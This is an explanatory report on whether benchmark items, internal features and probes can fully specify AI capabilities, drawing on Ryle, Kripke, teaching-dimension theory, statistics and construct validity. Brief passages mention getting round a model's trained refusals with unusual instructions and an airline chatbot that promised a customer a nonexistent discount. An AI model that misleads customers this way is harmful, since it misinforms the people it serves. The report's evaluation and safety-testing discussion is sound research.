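# Whether AI capabilities can be fully specified by benchmarks, features and probes

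## What a capability is and what it would mean to specify one fully

A capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is something the system would reliably succeed at if someone set it to do it. Examples include passing a bar exam and writing a phishing email that fools people. Regulators want to know which capabilities a system has so that they can judge its risks, and companies want to know before they give it work. Research into this question is called capability evaluation. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as finding out what AI systems can and cannot do, and points out that several provisions of the European Union's AI Act already rely on standard tests.

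Evaluators usually end up with a list, mostly of test scores, though some researchers now also list concepts they have located inside a system's network. The question is whether such a list can capture a capability completely, or whether only a skilled judge can recognize competence, by considering many signs together that the judge could not write down in full.

This report uses one example throughout: whether a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text to predict what comes next, can repair bugs in a software project. In one case, the model receives the files of a scheduling program and a user's complaint that meetings appear an hour early all summer. The program mistakenly applies the winter clock setting all year. The model has to find this mistake and fix the code without breaking anything else.

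### Capability and performance

A system's performance is what it actually did on a given occasion, under given instructions and limits. Here, performance is a poor guide to capability whether the system fails or succeeds. If it fails on this task, the software that passes files to the model may have cut the crucial file off halfway. If it succeeds, it may have simply added an hour to every meeting, which corrects July meetings but makes January ones wrong, and the project's own tests may miss the error because they contain only July meetings.

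The linguist Noam Chomsky (1965) drew this distinction for language, separating competence, a speaker's knowledge of the language, from performance, the use of language in actual situations. Real speech is full of false starts and changes of plan, so a transcript does not directly reflect the rules the speaker has mastered. Linguists have to infer those rules from what the speaker says.

Firestone's (2020) *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* applies this distinction to machines, using infants and chimpanzees as examples. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't know that things fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. When psychologists showed them puppet shows, they stared measurably longer at an object floating without support than at one resting on a surface. Firestone takes this to mean that they knew about gravity all along. The chimpanzee Nim is the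 opposite case. Researchers suspected that the vocal tract kept chimpanzees from speaking, so they raised Nim among people and taught him sign language, but he never learned its syntax. Since he failed even without the suspected obstacle, it is safer to conclude that he lacked the competence.

Nim's case is also a reason not to use the distinction to excuse every failure as bad luck with the circumstances. An evaluator who blames a constraint should lift the constraint and test again. With language models this often changes the result. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that cannot answer a psychological test in the required format, yet may show the relevant competence in the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers.

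Competence in Chomsky's sense is closely related to capability as defined above, but it is possible to have the first without the second, because competence is knowledge inside the speaker and a capability is a standing readiness to succeed. In *The Concept of Mind*, the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) describes a boy who can recite the rules of chess accurately but cannot make the moves, and he denies that such a boy knows how to play. A model might likewise encode plenty of information about time zones and never manage to fix a time-zone bug. So evidence of what is inside a model is not by itself evidence of a capability, though it may well help to explain one.

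### Succeeding if it "tried"

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin make the fullest attempt to say what a model's capability is. They reach their answer by correcting simpler ones.

A single success isn't enough to show that a model has a capability. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model that ignores its input and picks every next word-piece at random. It could produce any text by chance, including a perfect bug repair, but nobody would credit it with the ability to repair bugs. So the model has to succeed reliably across a range of cases, though not under all conditions. Changing the wording of the instructions, or the way software picks the model's output from its probabilities, can raise or lower its scores a good deal, and it would be odd to say that the capability comes and goes with these changes. That suggests a second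 attempt at a definition, that a model can do X if there are some conditions under which it reliably does X.

This still allows coincidences. A model told to output 57 whatever anyone asks will answer 23 + 34 correctly without doing any addition. Harding and Sharadin cite a less artificial case, the language model BERT, which scored well on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. Much of its success came from crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers built examples in which those rules gave the wrong answer, its performance dropped.

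Their final analysis is therefore a conditional. A model is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it succeeds at X reliably across cases when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X. For convenience, they call meeting that "when" clause "trying", without attributing any will or wish to the model. Their test for trying is whether the output changes when someone changes the input in a way that matters to X, and stays the same when the change doesn't matter to X. For addition, replacing 23 with 24 matters and replacing "+" with "plus" does not. An evaluator then discards the outputs that fail the test and measures the success rate among the rest.

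In the scheduling bug, moving the fault into a different function would be a change that matters, and the model's repair ought to move with it. Rewording the complaint or renaming the variables would not matter. These changes would tend to expose a model that had merely memorised the published repair of a well-known project. The requirement that the output stay the same under irrelevant changes needs some loosening, though, because the repaired code will contain the new variable names and many different repairs are equally good. "The same output" has to mean something like "a repair that does the same thing", and someone has to judge when that is so. Harding and Sharadin concede that for some capabilities, such as translation, any change to the input may matter, and that a purely behavioural test cannot separate two capabilities that would produce identical behaviour under all conditions.

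Analyses of this kind face a long-known difficulty, which Keith Lehrer pressed in 1968. Sam has such a strong phobia of red candies that she cannot even try to take one. If she tried, she would succeed, since there is nothing wrong with her arm. The conditional is true, yet it seems she cannot take one. Treating an ability as a disposition to succeed when trying does not obviously help. In *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, Vetter and Jaster (2017) found that such accounts inherit some of the older analysis's problems.

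A model can be in a similar position to Sam. Suppose developers have trained a model to decline every request to change code. If some unusual instruction gets round the refusals and the model produces good repairs, the analysis sensibly implies that the model had the capability and ordinary conditions hid it. But if no instruction gets round them, the model never "tries", and a plain if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Read that way, the analysis would imply that the model has every capability it never attempts to use. Harding and Sharadin advise wariness wherever a model tries on only a narrow range of cases, and suggest looking at its internal states instead. That is good advice about evidence, but the definition itself also seems to need a clause requiring the model to try often enough for its success rate to be informative.

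A claim about a capability should also say what has the capability. Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its architecture and its weights, the numbers set by training. They count everything around the model as background conditions, except that whatever evaluators hold fixed in all their tests may as well count as part of the model. This exception nearly always applies to bug repair, because a language model only outputs text and needs surrounding code, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness, to open files, run tests and feed the results back. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, go further and argue that intelligence always belongs to an agent together with its context, because the agent's performance generally does not carry over when the context changes. Whether or not they are right, a claim about bug repair should name the harness along with the model.

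### Dispositions with many manifestations

A capability, on all these accounts, is at least something like a disposition, a property that a thing has because of what it would do under certain conditions. The stock example is brittle glass, which may go a century without breaking but would shatter if struck. Dispositions like this, which Ryle calls single-track, show up in nearly the same way every time, so a complete description of one is short.

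Ryle thought that philosophers had relied for too long on the brittleness of glass as their model of a disposition. Even hardness shows itself in more varied ways, since a hard object resists deformation, makes a sharp sound when tapped, hurts whoever bumps into it and makes a ball bounce. Qualities of mind can show themselves in ways that have no statable limit, and Ryle calls their exercises "indefinitely heterogeneous". To show the particular pride of the heroine of *Pride and Prejudice*, Jane Austen had to follow her through a great many situations. No formula of the type "she tends to do this whenever that happens" could have replaced them.

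Ryle's example of a soldier who hits the bull's eye comes closest to the present subject. To judge whether the shot was luck or skill, Ryle considers several kinds of evidence, none of which is decisive alone: the soldier's next shots, what happens when the wind picks up or the target moves, how he checks his breathing, his excuses when he misses, and the advice he gives his neighbour about refraction.

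A programmer who is good at repairing bugs is also hard to identify by any single sign. Given the scheduling complaint, she might ask which country the user lives in, or notice that the reminder emails contain the same mistake. She might write a test for a January meeting before changing any code, or reject the tempting repair that adds an hour. Another programmer might do none of this and be just as good.

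Ryle thought that spelling out what a skill amounts to would take an endless series of if-then statements, but that a handful of observations is often enough to decide whether someone has it. A "modest assemblage" of varied performances, he says, generally settles beyond reasonable doubt whether a man can shoot. Much of the disagreement about lists depends on whether the list is meant to spell out a skill or to help decide whether someone has it.

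### What goes on the list

An item is a question or task together with a rule for scoring the answer. To turn the scheduling bug into an item, someone packages the faulty project with the user's complaint, holds back a set of tests, and counts a repair as correct if it passes them. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, which evaluators use to compare systems. One benchmark might contain five hundred such bugs and score each system by the percentage it repairs. That percentage might measure skill at repairing bugs or something narrower. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its makers claim it measures.

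Other entries describe the inside of the model. As a network processes text, it computes long rows of numbers called activations. A feature is a property that the network represents internally. Researchers usually model it as a direction in the space of activations and give it a name, perhaps "this code converts between time zones". Yetman (2025) notes in *Representation in large language models* that people in machine learning use "feature" sometimes for the internal pattern and sometimes for what the pattern stands for. Here it means the property, and the direction is how the network represents that property. A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a chosen property from the activations. For example, a researcher could record a model's activations on thousands of lines of code, some faulty and some sound, and train a probe to tell from the activations alone which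 lines contain a fault.

### Three senses of "fully"

A list of such entries might be full as a definition, so that having the capability and satisfying the entries would be the same thing. "Shatters when struck" comes close to defining brittleness in this way. Harding and Sharadin deny that benchmarks could define a model's capabilities. Most capabilities have no benchmark, and each benchmark fixes one particular way of turning an ability into questions. Some capabilities may never have a good benchmark that works independently of the researcher who applies it. Harding and Sharadin's examples include writing beautiful poetry and organising one particular user's calendar.

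A list might instead be full in the sense of coverage, which means that it specifies how the system behaves on every case in a stated domain. How hard this is depends on the domain. The record of results already covers the five hundred bugs on the benchmark, but a list covering every bug in every scheduling program would have to include cases that nobody has run. A list can also cover its domain perfectly without defining the capability. Harding and Sharadin give the example of Kevin, whose job is to tell Ming vases from forgeries and who has memorised the right label for each vase he has seen. As long as only those vases come through the auction house, a list of his labels predicts every verdict he will give, even though he lacks the general ability to detect a forgery.

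Finally, a list might be full as evidence, meaning that it contains enough information for a stated decision. A team that wants the model to suggest repairs, each of which a programmer will check, can decide on fairly little evidence. A team that wants it to change payment software overnight, unsupervised, needs much more. Ryle's modest assemblage is full as evidence, though by his own account it falls far short of a definition.

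In the sense of coverage, a complete specification of every language model already exists. It is the model's weights. Given the text so far, cut into word-pieces called tokens, the weights determine a score z for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token v:

P(v | text so far) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_u exp(z_u / T)

The sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the tokens with the highest scores. The probability of a sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The model's chance of repairing the scheduling bug, under those instructions and that temperature, is the total probability of all the sequences that would repair it. If a harness runs the code and feeds back the results, we also have to specify how the project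 responds. The only thing then left open about the model's behaviour is which tokens are randomly drawn.

Nobody could use this. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 different texts of a thousand tokens, so no one will ever compute the sum, and a person reading through billions of weights will not find anything about bugs. In practice, the only way to learn from the weights whether the model can repair a bug is to test it by running it. The dispute must therefore be about a description that people can read and use, since some finite object already determines what a model does. Such a description would be short enough to grasp, use terms people understand, and let them predict how the system will do on work they have not yet given it.

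### The two views

The enumerative view is that a list of benchmark items, features or probe readings can fully describe a capability. Its defenders argue that if one system can repair bugs and another cannot, they must differ either in what they would do in some situation or in what happens inside them. Someone can then find that difference, whatever it is, and add it to the list. Sensible defenders do not claim that today's benchmarks already provide a full description.

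An endless variety of manifestations doesn't rule out a finite description either. There are infinitely many sums, but a method taught in school covers them all. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, discussing Ryle in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, uses a bank account as an example of a disposition with many tracks. The bank will honour payments up to a certain amount, charge for the state of the account and pay out notes in certain denominations, and these are part of an indefinitely large system of interlocking if-thens. Yet the bank runs its accounts by rules that its staff can write down. Defenders of lists can say that a description of bug repair would only be longer and less tidy.

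They can say something similar about the skilled judge. If an experienced programmer rightly prefers one repair to another, she is responding to something in the code or in how the system arrived at it. She may be unable to name it, but a patient investigator could, and it would then be added to the list. Entries of different kinds can also support each other. Van Duijn and colleagues hold that the case for a capability is strong when a model's behaviour holds up when the test is changed, the relevant information is present in its activations, and experiments show that the model uses that information. A list that combined this evidence would be far better than a table of scores.

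On the joint-reading view, one can come to know a capability only by reading its many manifestations together, and no list can replace that reading. The view does not require a hidden extra ingredient that tests fail to reach. Ryle describes a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries and offices and then asks where the University is. The University is the way everything he has seen is organized, not another building. On this view, a capability is related to its manifestations in the same way.

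Lists of signs run into trouble because the value of each sign depends on the others. Passing the tests is good evidence for a repair, unless the new code adds an hour to everything and the tests contain only July meetings. A failed repair may be strong evidence of a system's ability if the system identified the winter clock setting as the cause in its notes and then ran out of time. Fifty signs that are each either present or absent can combine in about 10^15 ways, which is too many to list, and the next project will bring new signs. An experienced programmer can judge these combinations without consulting a table because she has seen many repairs and how they turned out. Part of what she learned is tacit knowledge, which shows in what she can do or recognise but which she cannot fully put into words. Ryle's wit, similarly, can make good jokes and spot bad ones but has no recipe for doing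 either.

The two sides can agree about each case after the event. Once the programmer has explained what was wrong with the July repair, anyone can add "check a January meeting" to the list. Experienced programmers could then study samples of work from two systems with identical entries on the improved list and predict which system will do better on new bugs. If they are right more often than chance, the list has missed something, and someone can look for the missing entry and add that too. Defenders of the enumerative view expect these additions to end while the list is still short enough to use, but defenders of the joint-reading view think there will always be another entry to add.

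## What a finite list of test items can and cannot establish

Even if a model has repaired all five hundred bugs on a benchmark, those results alone do not establish that it can repair bugs. That claim also covers bugs the model has never seen, and any finite set of answers fits many different functions, where a function is a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. Philosophers call this problem underdetermination.

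A finite list of test answers does not determine a function's outputs on untested inputs. If a function matches every recorded answer, changing its output on an untested input produces a different function that matches them equally well. *Benchmarks as Microscopes* (Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) gives the everyday example of an exam on which a studious scholar and an answer key, which is only a piece of paper, both score 100%.

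The premise about capabilities is easier to dispute, since someone could claim only that the model can repair these five hundred bugs under these instructions. But nearly every useful claim about a capability also covers cases that weren't tested.

### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the best-known illustration in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). He imagines someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. When she works out 68 + 57 she gets 125. A sceptic tells her that, to be faithful to her own past use of "+", she should have said 5. According to the sceptic, she has never meant addition by that sign. She has meant quaddition, or "quus" for short:

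x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum she has ever done agrees with both functions.

Kripke calls the sceptic's proposal "absolutely wild". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that he takes it seriously because it is logically possible, so some fact about her ought to show that it is false. The sceptic lets her search for this fact with a perfect memory and full access to her own mind and behaviour. Her disposition to answer with the sum does not settle the matter, because some numbers are too long for her to take in. She has no disposition to add those, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for them. The sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. Miller, in *Kripke’s Wittgenstein’s Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, stresses that even an omniscient observer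 would find nothing that makes it true that she meant plus, so the conclusion does not depend on the limits of our knowledge.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* separates two ways in which 125 can be correct. It is the sum of 68 and 57, which the sceptic never disputes, and it is the right answer given what the speaker means by "+", which the sceptic does dispute. People who test AI systems don't need to share this doubt, because a benchmark's scoring rule already settles what "+" means. There is also a fact about how the model will respond to 68 + 57, since its weights fix the probability of every answer, but the evaluator doesn't know that fact before running the model. Kripke's example still supports the more modest point that the sums tested so far leave the next answer open. Testing 68 + 57 rules out his version of quus, but not another version that goes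 wrong from 69 onwards.

Real models sometimes behave a little like quus. In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on multiplication. He told it to reply with only the integer and checked every pair of numbers in increasing order. It got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right, but then answered 10,314 for 127 × 82 instead of 10,414.

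Plus might still be the better guess because it is simpler. The philosopher David Lewis defended a related answer to Kripke, that adding is a more natural way of going on than quadding, which is "worse by a disjunction". Critics reply that a speaker knows directly what she means, without inferring it from her past usage. An evaluator does have to infer from outside, so that objection doesn't apply, and simplicity is a more promising guide here than it was in Kripke's case. But the evaluator needs some reason to think that training produces functions that look simple to us, and Sato's result suggests that this shouldn't be assumed.

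### How many items it takes

The number of items that would settle the matter depends on which functions the evaluator has to tell apart. The computer scientists Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, made this exact. They imagine a teacher who already knows the right function and shows a learner labelled examples, that is, inputs together with their correct outputs. The teacher stops when only one function in an agreed class fits all the examples. The teaching dimension of the class is the number of examples this takes for the function that is hardest to single out:

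TD(C) = max over c in C of ( min over T in T(c) of |T| )

Here C is the class of functions, T(c) contains every set of labelled examples that fits c and no other function in C, and |T| is the number of examples in one such set T.

Consider a test with 100 items, ordered from easiest to hardest, and a function that represents whether a system passes or fails each one. We assume for now that the system gets the same result every time it tries an item. If the evaluators know that it follows a threshold rule, passing every item up to some level of difficulty and failing every harder one, then a pass on item 60 and a failure on item 61 determine the other 98 results. A pass on item 100 is enough to determine all the others. Any threshold function on this test can therefore be identified from at most two well-chosen results, and some require both, so the class has a teaching dimension of 2.

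Now suppose the evaluators know instead that the system either never fails or fails on exactly one of the 100 items, which could be any of them. There are 101 possible functions, as many as there were possible thresholds, but a pass on item 1 rules out only the function that fails on item 1. After 99 passes, the evaluators still cannot distinguish a flawless system from one that fails on the remaining item, so showing that the system never fails takes all 100 items. Goldman and Kearns use a class of this kind to show that the teaching dimension can be as large as one less than the number of functions, which is the maximum for any class.

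The class is so hard to teach only because it includes the flawless function. If the system has a flaw, one failed item identifies the function completely. Goldman and Kearns prove that removing the flawless function from the class reduces the teaching dimension from 100 to 1.

Evaluators are worse off than teachers because they don't know in advance which examples to choose. They can find a threshold by testing the middle of the remaining range each time, which takes up to seven items where the teacher needed two. If they know there is exactly one flaw but not where it is, they may need 99 items where the teacher needed one. If they assume nothing about the system, 90 results still leave 1,024 of the 2^100 patterns of passes and failures possible.

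Under a strong assumption, a few test items can determine how a system would do on a great many others. Suppose that a system's success at repairing bugs depends on the size of the project and the length of the bug report, each on a scale from 1 to 100, and that it succeeds exactly when both lie within certain ranges. On a chart of the 10,000 combinations, its successes fill a rectangle. Goldman and Kearns show that six examples determine this rectangle: two opposite corners and, for each corner, the two neighbouring points just outside. With d scales, the number is 2 + 2d, so 22 examples would be enough for ten scales, which have 10^20 combinations.

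Real systems do not seem to have such tidy boundaries, at least on multiplication. Sato also tested Qwen2.5-72B, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. It multiplied correctly up to 42 × 42 and made an error at the next size up. It still got 98.6% of all products up to 99 × 99 right, including about 98% of those beyond 42 × 42, whereas under a threshold rule it would have failed all of the larger ones. A smaller model in the same family had the same overall accuracy, but its errors began at 34. The failures are scattered among many successes, much as in the class where an evaluator has to check every item.

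### What a clean record is worth

It is much cheaper to show that a system rarely fails than that it never does. If a system fails on a fraction p of the cases it meets, its chance of getting through n independent items without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n

For 300 items without a failure, the bound is about 1%. Doctors use the same shortcut. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995) recommended it for series of more than 30 patients, as a reminder to surgeons who reported operations with no deaths or complications. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, 2002) describe it as very accurate for large n and add that the exact bound isn't hard to compute.

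A system that fails 1% of the time would still pass 300 test items without a failure about once in twenty tries. A clean record on 300 items is therefore compatible with about 10,000 failures in a million uses, though the true number could be zero. An evaluator would need about three million items without a failure to rule out, with the same confidence, a failure rate above one in a million.

Even the 1% holds only if the items are a fair sample of the uses. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2026) gives sufficient conditions for inferring expected performance from a test score: the test data are independent of the model, the items are drawn independently from the same distribution as the cases of interest, and there are enough items. Weaker conditions are sometimes enough, but with wider margins of error.

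Benchmarks of bug repair can easily break these conditions. If the published repairs were in the model's training data, the items are not independent of the model. The items may also not be independent of each other. If three hundred items are ten bugs, each copied into thirty slightly different projects, they carry about as much information as ten items, and ten items with no failures give an upper bound of 26% on the failure rate. And if the bugs came from small, well-documented projects and the customer has a large, neglected one, the bound applies to the wrong population.

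Evaluators can sometimes learn more from a test by estimating how probable a failure is on each query, instead of recording only a pass or a fail. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for unwanted behaviours such as helping with a dangerous chemical synthesis. A query that produces such help once in 10,000 runs will almost always look harmless in a single run. They found that the highest of these probabilities grows predictably with the number of queries, and they used this to forecast which behaviours would emerge with up to a thousand times as many queries. Evaluators can therefore use a small test to predict some failures that a simple count would miss, provided the trend continues and later queries resemble the earlier ones.

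### The reply from ordinary science

Defenders of lists can answer that this problem is not specific to AI. Chemists measure the melting point of a few samples of copper and publish one figure for all copper. Their measurements also fit endless hypotheses on which the next sample melts at some other temperature, but chemists dismiss these because they have good reason to think that pure samples of an element melt at the same temperature. All empirical science relies on background assumptions to generalize from finite data, and it would be odd to hold AI evaluation to a stricter standard.

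Freiesleben and Zezulka put the pattern in a formula:

M(F) ∧ A → I

A conclusion drawn from a benchmark depends on what the benchmark measured about a set of models and on further assumptions. One proposed method is for researchers to state the conclusion first, list the assumptions it needs, collect evidence for and against each, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports. For example, to conclude from scores on ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled photographs, that the field is getting better at classifying images in general, researchers have to assume that the gains carry over to other collections of images and that the test is a good stand-in for the general task.

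This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that underdetermination makes testing pointless. But it implies that the items specify the capability only in combination with A, which is not itself an item. A pass on item 60 and a failure on item 61 locate a threshold if there is one, but they can't show that there is one. A defender of the enumerative view can reasonably add "follows a threshold rule" to the list, but that entry then needs evidence, and further items can refute it more easily than they can establish it.

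We can generalize from a few tests of copper because we know a great deal of chemistry, and from school exams because we have long experience of pupils. We have much less evidence about language models, and what we know about people can mislead us. In Sato's tests, one small Qwen model got every product up to 20 × 20 right but answered 42 for 1 × 21, which a teacher would not think to check with a child who had got the others right.

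Narrower claims about a model require fewer assumptions. Saxon and colleagues argue that benchmark scores often predict scores on similar tests but can't characterize broader capabilities, and they prefer tests for narrow jobs whose limits an expert can describe. They discuss an Air Canada chatbot that promised a customer a discount the airline didn't offer, which a Canadian court made the airline pay. General benchmarks would probably not have predicted this error. However, although the possible conversations are unlimited, the airline's policy has a finite number of rules, so a developer could have tested the chatbot on each one, with another language model playing confused, angry or scheming customers.

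None of this favours the joint-reading view by itself. An experienced programmer who has read fifty of a model's repairs has also seen a finite sample, so her verdict is underdetermined in the same way. If she predicts the next repair better than someone could from a table of scores, she must notice more in each repair or bring better assumptions to it.

### Why failed items do not prove inability

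A failed item refutes the claim that a system never fails under the conditions tested, but it doesn't show that the system lacks the capability. On Harding and Sharadin's analysis, a model has a capability if it reliably succeeds when it "tries" under even one set of conditions. To deny a capability is therefore to make a claim about all conditions, including every wording of the instructions, every tool and every answer format. Evaluators can try only some of these, so they have to generalise to untried conditions to deny a capability, just as they have to generalise to untested cases to assert one.

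Sato's results show how much a prompt's wording alone can matter. Under one prompt, the smallest Qwen2.5 model answered 2 for 1 × 1, so an evaluator who stopped there would have concluded that it couldn't multiply. When he told the same model that it was a calculator and asked it to "compute" the product, it got every product right up to 10 × 10. A larger model made its first errors just after 26 with one wording and just after 43 with another.

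Tools can matter even more. Sato notes that a model with a calculator might have no limit on multiplication. He excludes tools because he wants to study the model itself, and because a model with a calculator may not use it. That choice is reasonable, but it means his title's claim that GPT-5.2 "can't count to five" applies only to the model without tools. The claim is based on the model misjudging whether the string 11000 contains an odd number of 1s when told to give only the answer. The same model could write code to simulate fluids, and a program that counts 1s is far easier to write.

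This gap matters most when developers want to show that a system cannot do something dangerous. One method is to divide the dangerous task into steps and let the system try each step several times from a prepared starting position. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what developers can conclude if every attempt fails. In its example, the system fails all ten attempts at each of four steps, and the aim is 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1 in 100. If every failure in real use sends the system back to the beginning, the forty failures support that conclusion for up to 169 attempts, or 185 with a computer-assisted calculation. If the system keeps its progress after a failure, they support it for only 10 attempts.

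The difference comes from how the chances combine. If each attempt at a step has a small chance p of success, and there are B attempts in total, the chance of completing four steps is about B × p^4 when a failure erases all progress and about (B × p)^4 / 24 when it erases none. With p = 0.001 and B = 100, those chances are one in ten billion and one in 240,000.

Both results also assume that the system's chance of success at a step is never higher in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state that the test does not check this assumption. A better tool or a helpful hint from a user could make it false.

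### Definition, coverage and evidence

A finite list of test items cannot define a capability. A program that only looks up answers in a key can pass every item without having the capability, and a capable model can fail them because of a bad prompt.

A finite list of test items can fully cover some domains, and the teaching dimension measures how many items that takes. In a small closed domain, evaluators can test everything, as Sato did for products up to 126 × 126 under one prompt. In a large domain with a known and simple structure, a few well-chosen items are enough. Bug repair is neither small nor closed, and nobody has shown that success at it follows a simple rule, so no existing benchmark covers it.

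A finite list of test items can be enough evidence for a decision. If a model makes no bad repairs on a fair sample of 300 bugs, a team whose programmers check every suggestion can expect to reject about one in a hundred at worst, and may accept that rate. The same result isn't enough to justify unsupervised changes to payment software, because it is consistent with 10,000 faulty changes in a million. If a team wants to show that a model can't do something dangerous, a thousand failed attempts under one prompt may be weaker evidence than fifty under many prompts and with good tools.

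## Inferring abilities from benchmark scores

A model that repairs 400 of 500 bugs scores 80%, but a customer with a different project wants to know how good the model is at repairing bugs in general. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They have spent more than a century developing methods for inferring such traits from test answers, and AI researchers have begun to borrow these methods. If they work on language models, a short list of ability levels could replace an endless list of test items, which would greatly help the enumerative view.

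### What makes a test a measure of something

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept means nothing more than the operations by which we measure it, a position now called operationalism. Measuring a field with rods and measuring it with beams of light are different operations, so strictly they define two concepts of length, even if the numbers agree. Applied to AI, this view makes a capability identical to the benchmark score. A benchmark of five hundred bugs would define "repairing bugs", so it would make no sense to ask whether the benchmark measures that ability well.

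If operationalists are right that a capability is defined by the benchmark that measures it, then a list of benchmarks would fully specify a model's capabilities, but only by definition. Suppose someone finds that ten of the bugs in a bug-fixing benchmark come with faulty tests. We would want to say that the old scores were slightly wrong, but an operationalist can only say that the corrected benchmark measures a different capability.

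In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that a construct, a quality that no single test defines, gets its meaning from a network of expected relations to other things. Researchers can always extend this network. For example, a model's skill at repairing bugs should show up on several different sets of bugs, improve when developers train the model on more code, and have less to do with writing sonnets. Relations that hold support both the test and the theory behind it, but when one fails, researchers have to work out whether the test or the theory is at fault.

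Denny Borsboom and colleagues (2004) found this too permissive. In *The Concept of Validity*, they say that a test measures an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores, as differences in temperature cause differences in a thermometer's readings. A correlation is not enough to meet this standard. Height predicts vocabulary fairly well among schoolchildren, since both increase with age, but it doesn't measure vocabulary, because differences in vocabulary don't cause differences in height.

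Michael Kane, who worked on educational testing, focused on the argument that someone builds on a test rather than the test itself. To justify deploying a model on a customer's software because it scored 80%, a company has to assume that a repair that passes the hidden tests is a good repair, which human reviewers sometimes dispute. It also has to assume that the model would do as well on other bugs of the same kind, that the customer's bugs are of that kind, and that the remaining failures are tolerable. On Kane's view, each assumption needs its own support, so the same score can be valid for one use and invalid for another. Freiesleben and Zezulka's advice to state the conclusion and then list its assumptions is very similar.

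For a company's decision, Kane's account is the most useful of the four because it doesn't require anyone to settle what the capability is. But the enumerative view claims more than that a score can support a decision. It claims that a list of ability levels can describe what a system can do. For that, the levels should correspond to something in the system that makes it succeed or fail, and Borsboom's question is whether they do.

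Makers of benchmarks often skip all of these questions. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers said it did, and even a suggestion that the design better captured what users want counted as evidence. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. About 78% defined the quality they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

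The reviewers also found that about 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on data that was easy to get, while 17% drew at least some items at random from a defined set of tasks. Using easy sources can bias a test in ways that are hard to notice. Bean and colleagues point out that the writers of an exam taken without calculators choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on such an exam is weak evidence of how it would do on problems with larger numbers. The percentages are somewhat rough, because when two reviewers coded the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

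### From many scores to a few factors

Factor analysis is the standard way to turn many test scores into a few abilities. Its basic model is:

x = Lf + e

Here x is the list of one model's scores on p benchmarks, and f is the list of its levels on k latent factors, where k is smaller than p. L is a table of loadings, which show how strongly each factor is linked to each benchmark. The term e is the part of the scores that the factors don't account for, including chance and anything specific to a single benchmark.

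Suppose there are two factors, coding and knowledge, and a bug benchmark has a loading of 0.8 on coding and 0.3 on knowledge. A model that is one standard deviation above average in coding and two below average in knowledge should score 0.8 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) = 0.2 standard deviations above average on the benchmark, give or take the error. Strength in one factor makes up for weakness in the other because the factor model adds their contributions. Researchers can't observe the factor scores f, so they estimate them, along with the loadings L, from how the benchmark scores of many models rise and fall together.

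Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, uses mathematical reasoning as an example of how scores should correlate when benchmarks measure the same ability. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, which is called convergent validity. The benchmarks also need discriminant validity, which means that they correlate less with tests of other things. If scores on a mathematics benchmark were just as closely related to scores on a geography quiz, we would have no reason to speak of a mathematical ability in particular.

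Language models meet the first condition very easily but meet the second poorly. Kearns describes a study by Burnell and colleagues of 29 language models, in which the average correlation between two tasks was 0.56. In a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, it was 0.73. Ilić and Gignac expected to find separate factors like those in a leading theory of human intelligence, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit with them. They found one factor that loaded heavily on every test and accounted for about 66% of the variance, plus a smaller one that combined reading and writing with specialised knowledge.

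Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, have also found that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Their index uses 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale. In a separate analysis, Epoch's Greg Burnham found two components in benchmark scores, which he called general capability and "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. The ADeLe Team, which opposes inferring abilities this way, objects that Burnham used mostly reasoning and mathematics benchmarks.

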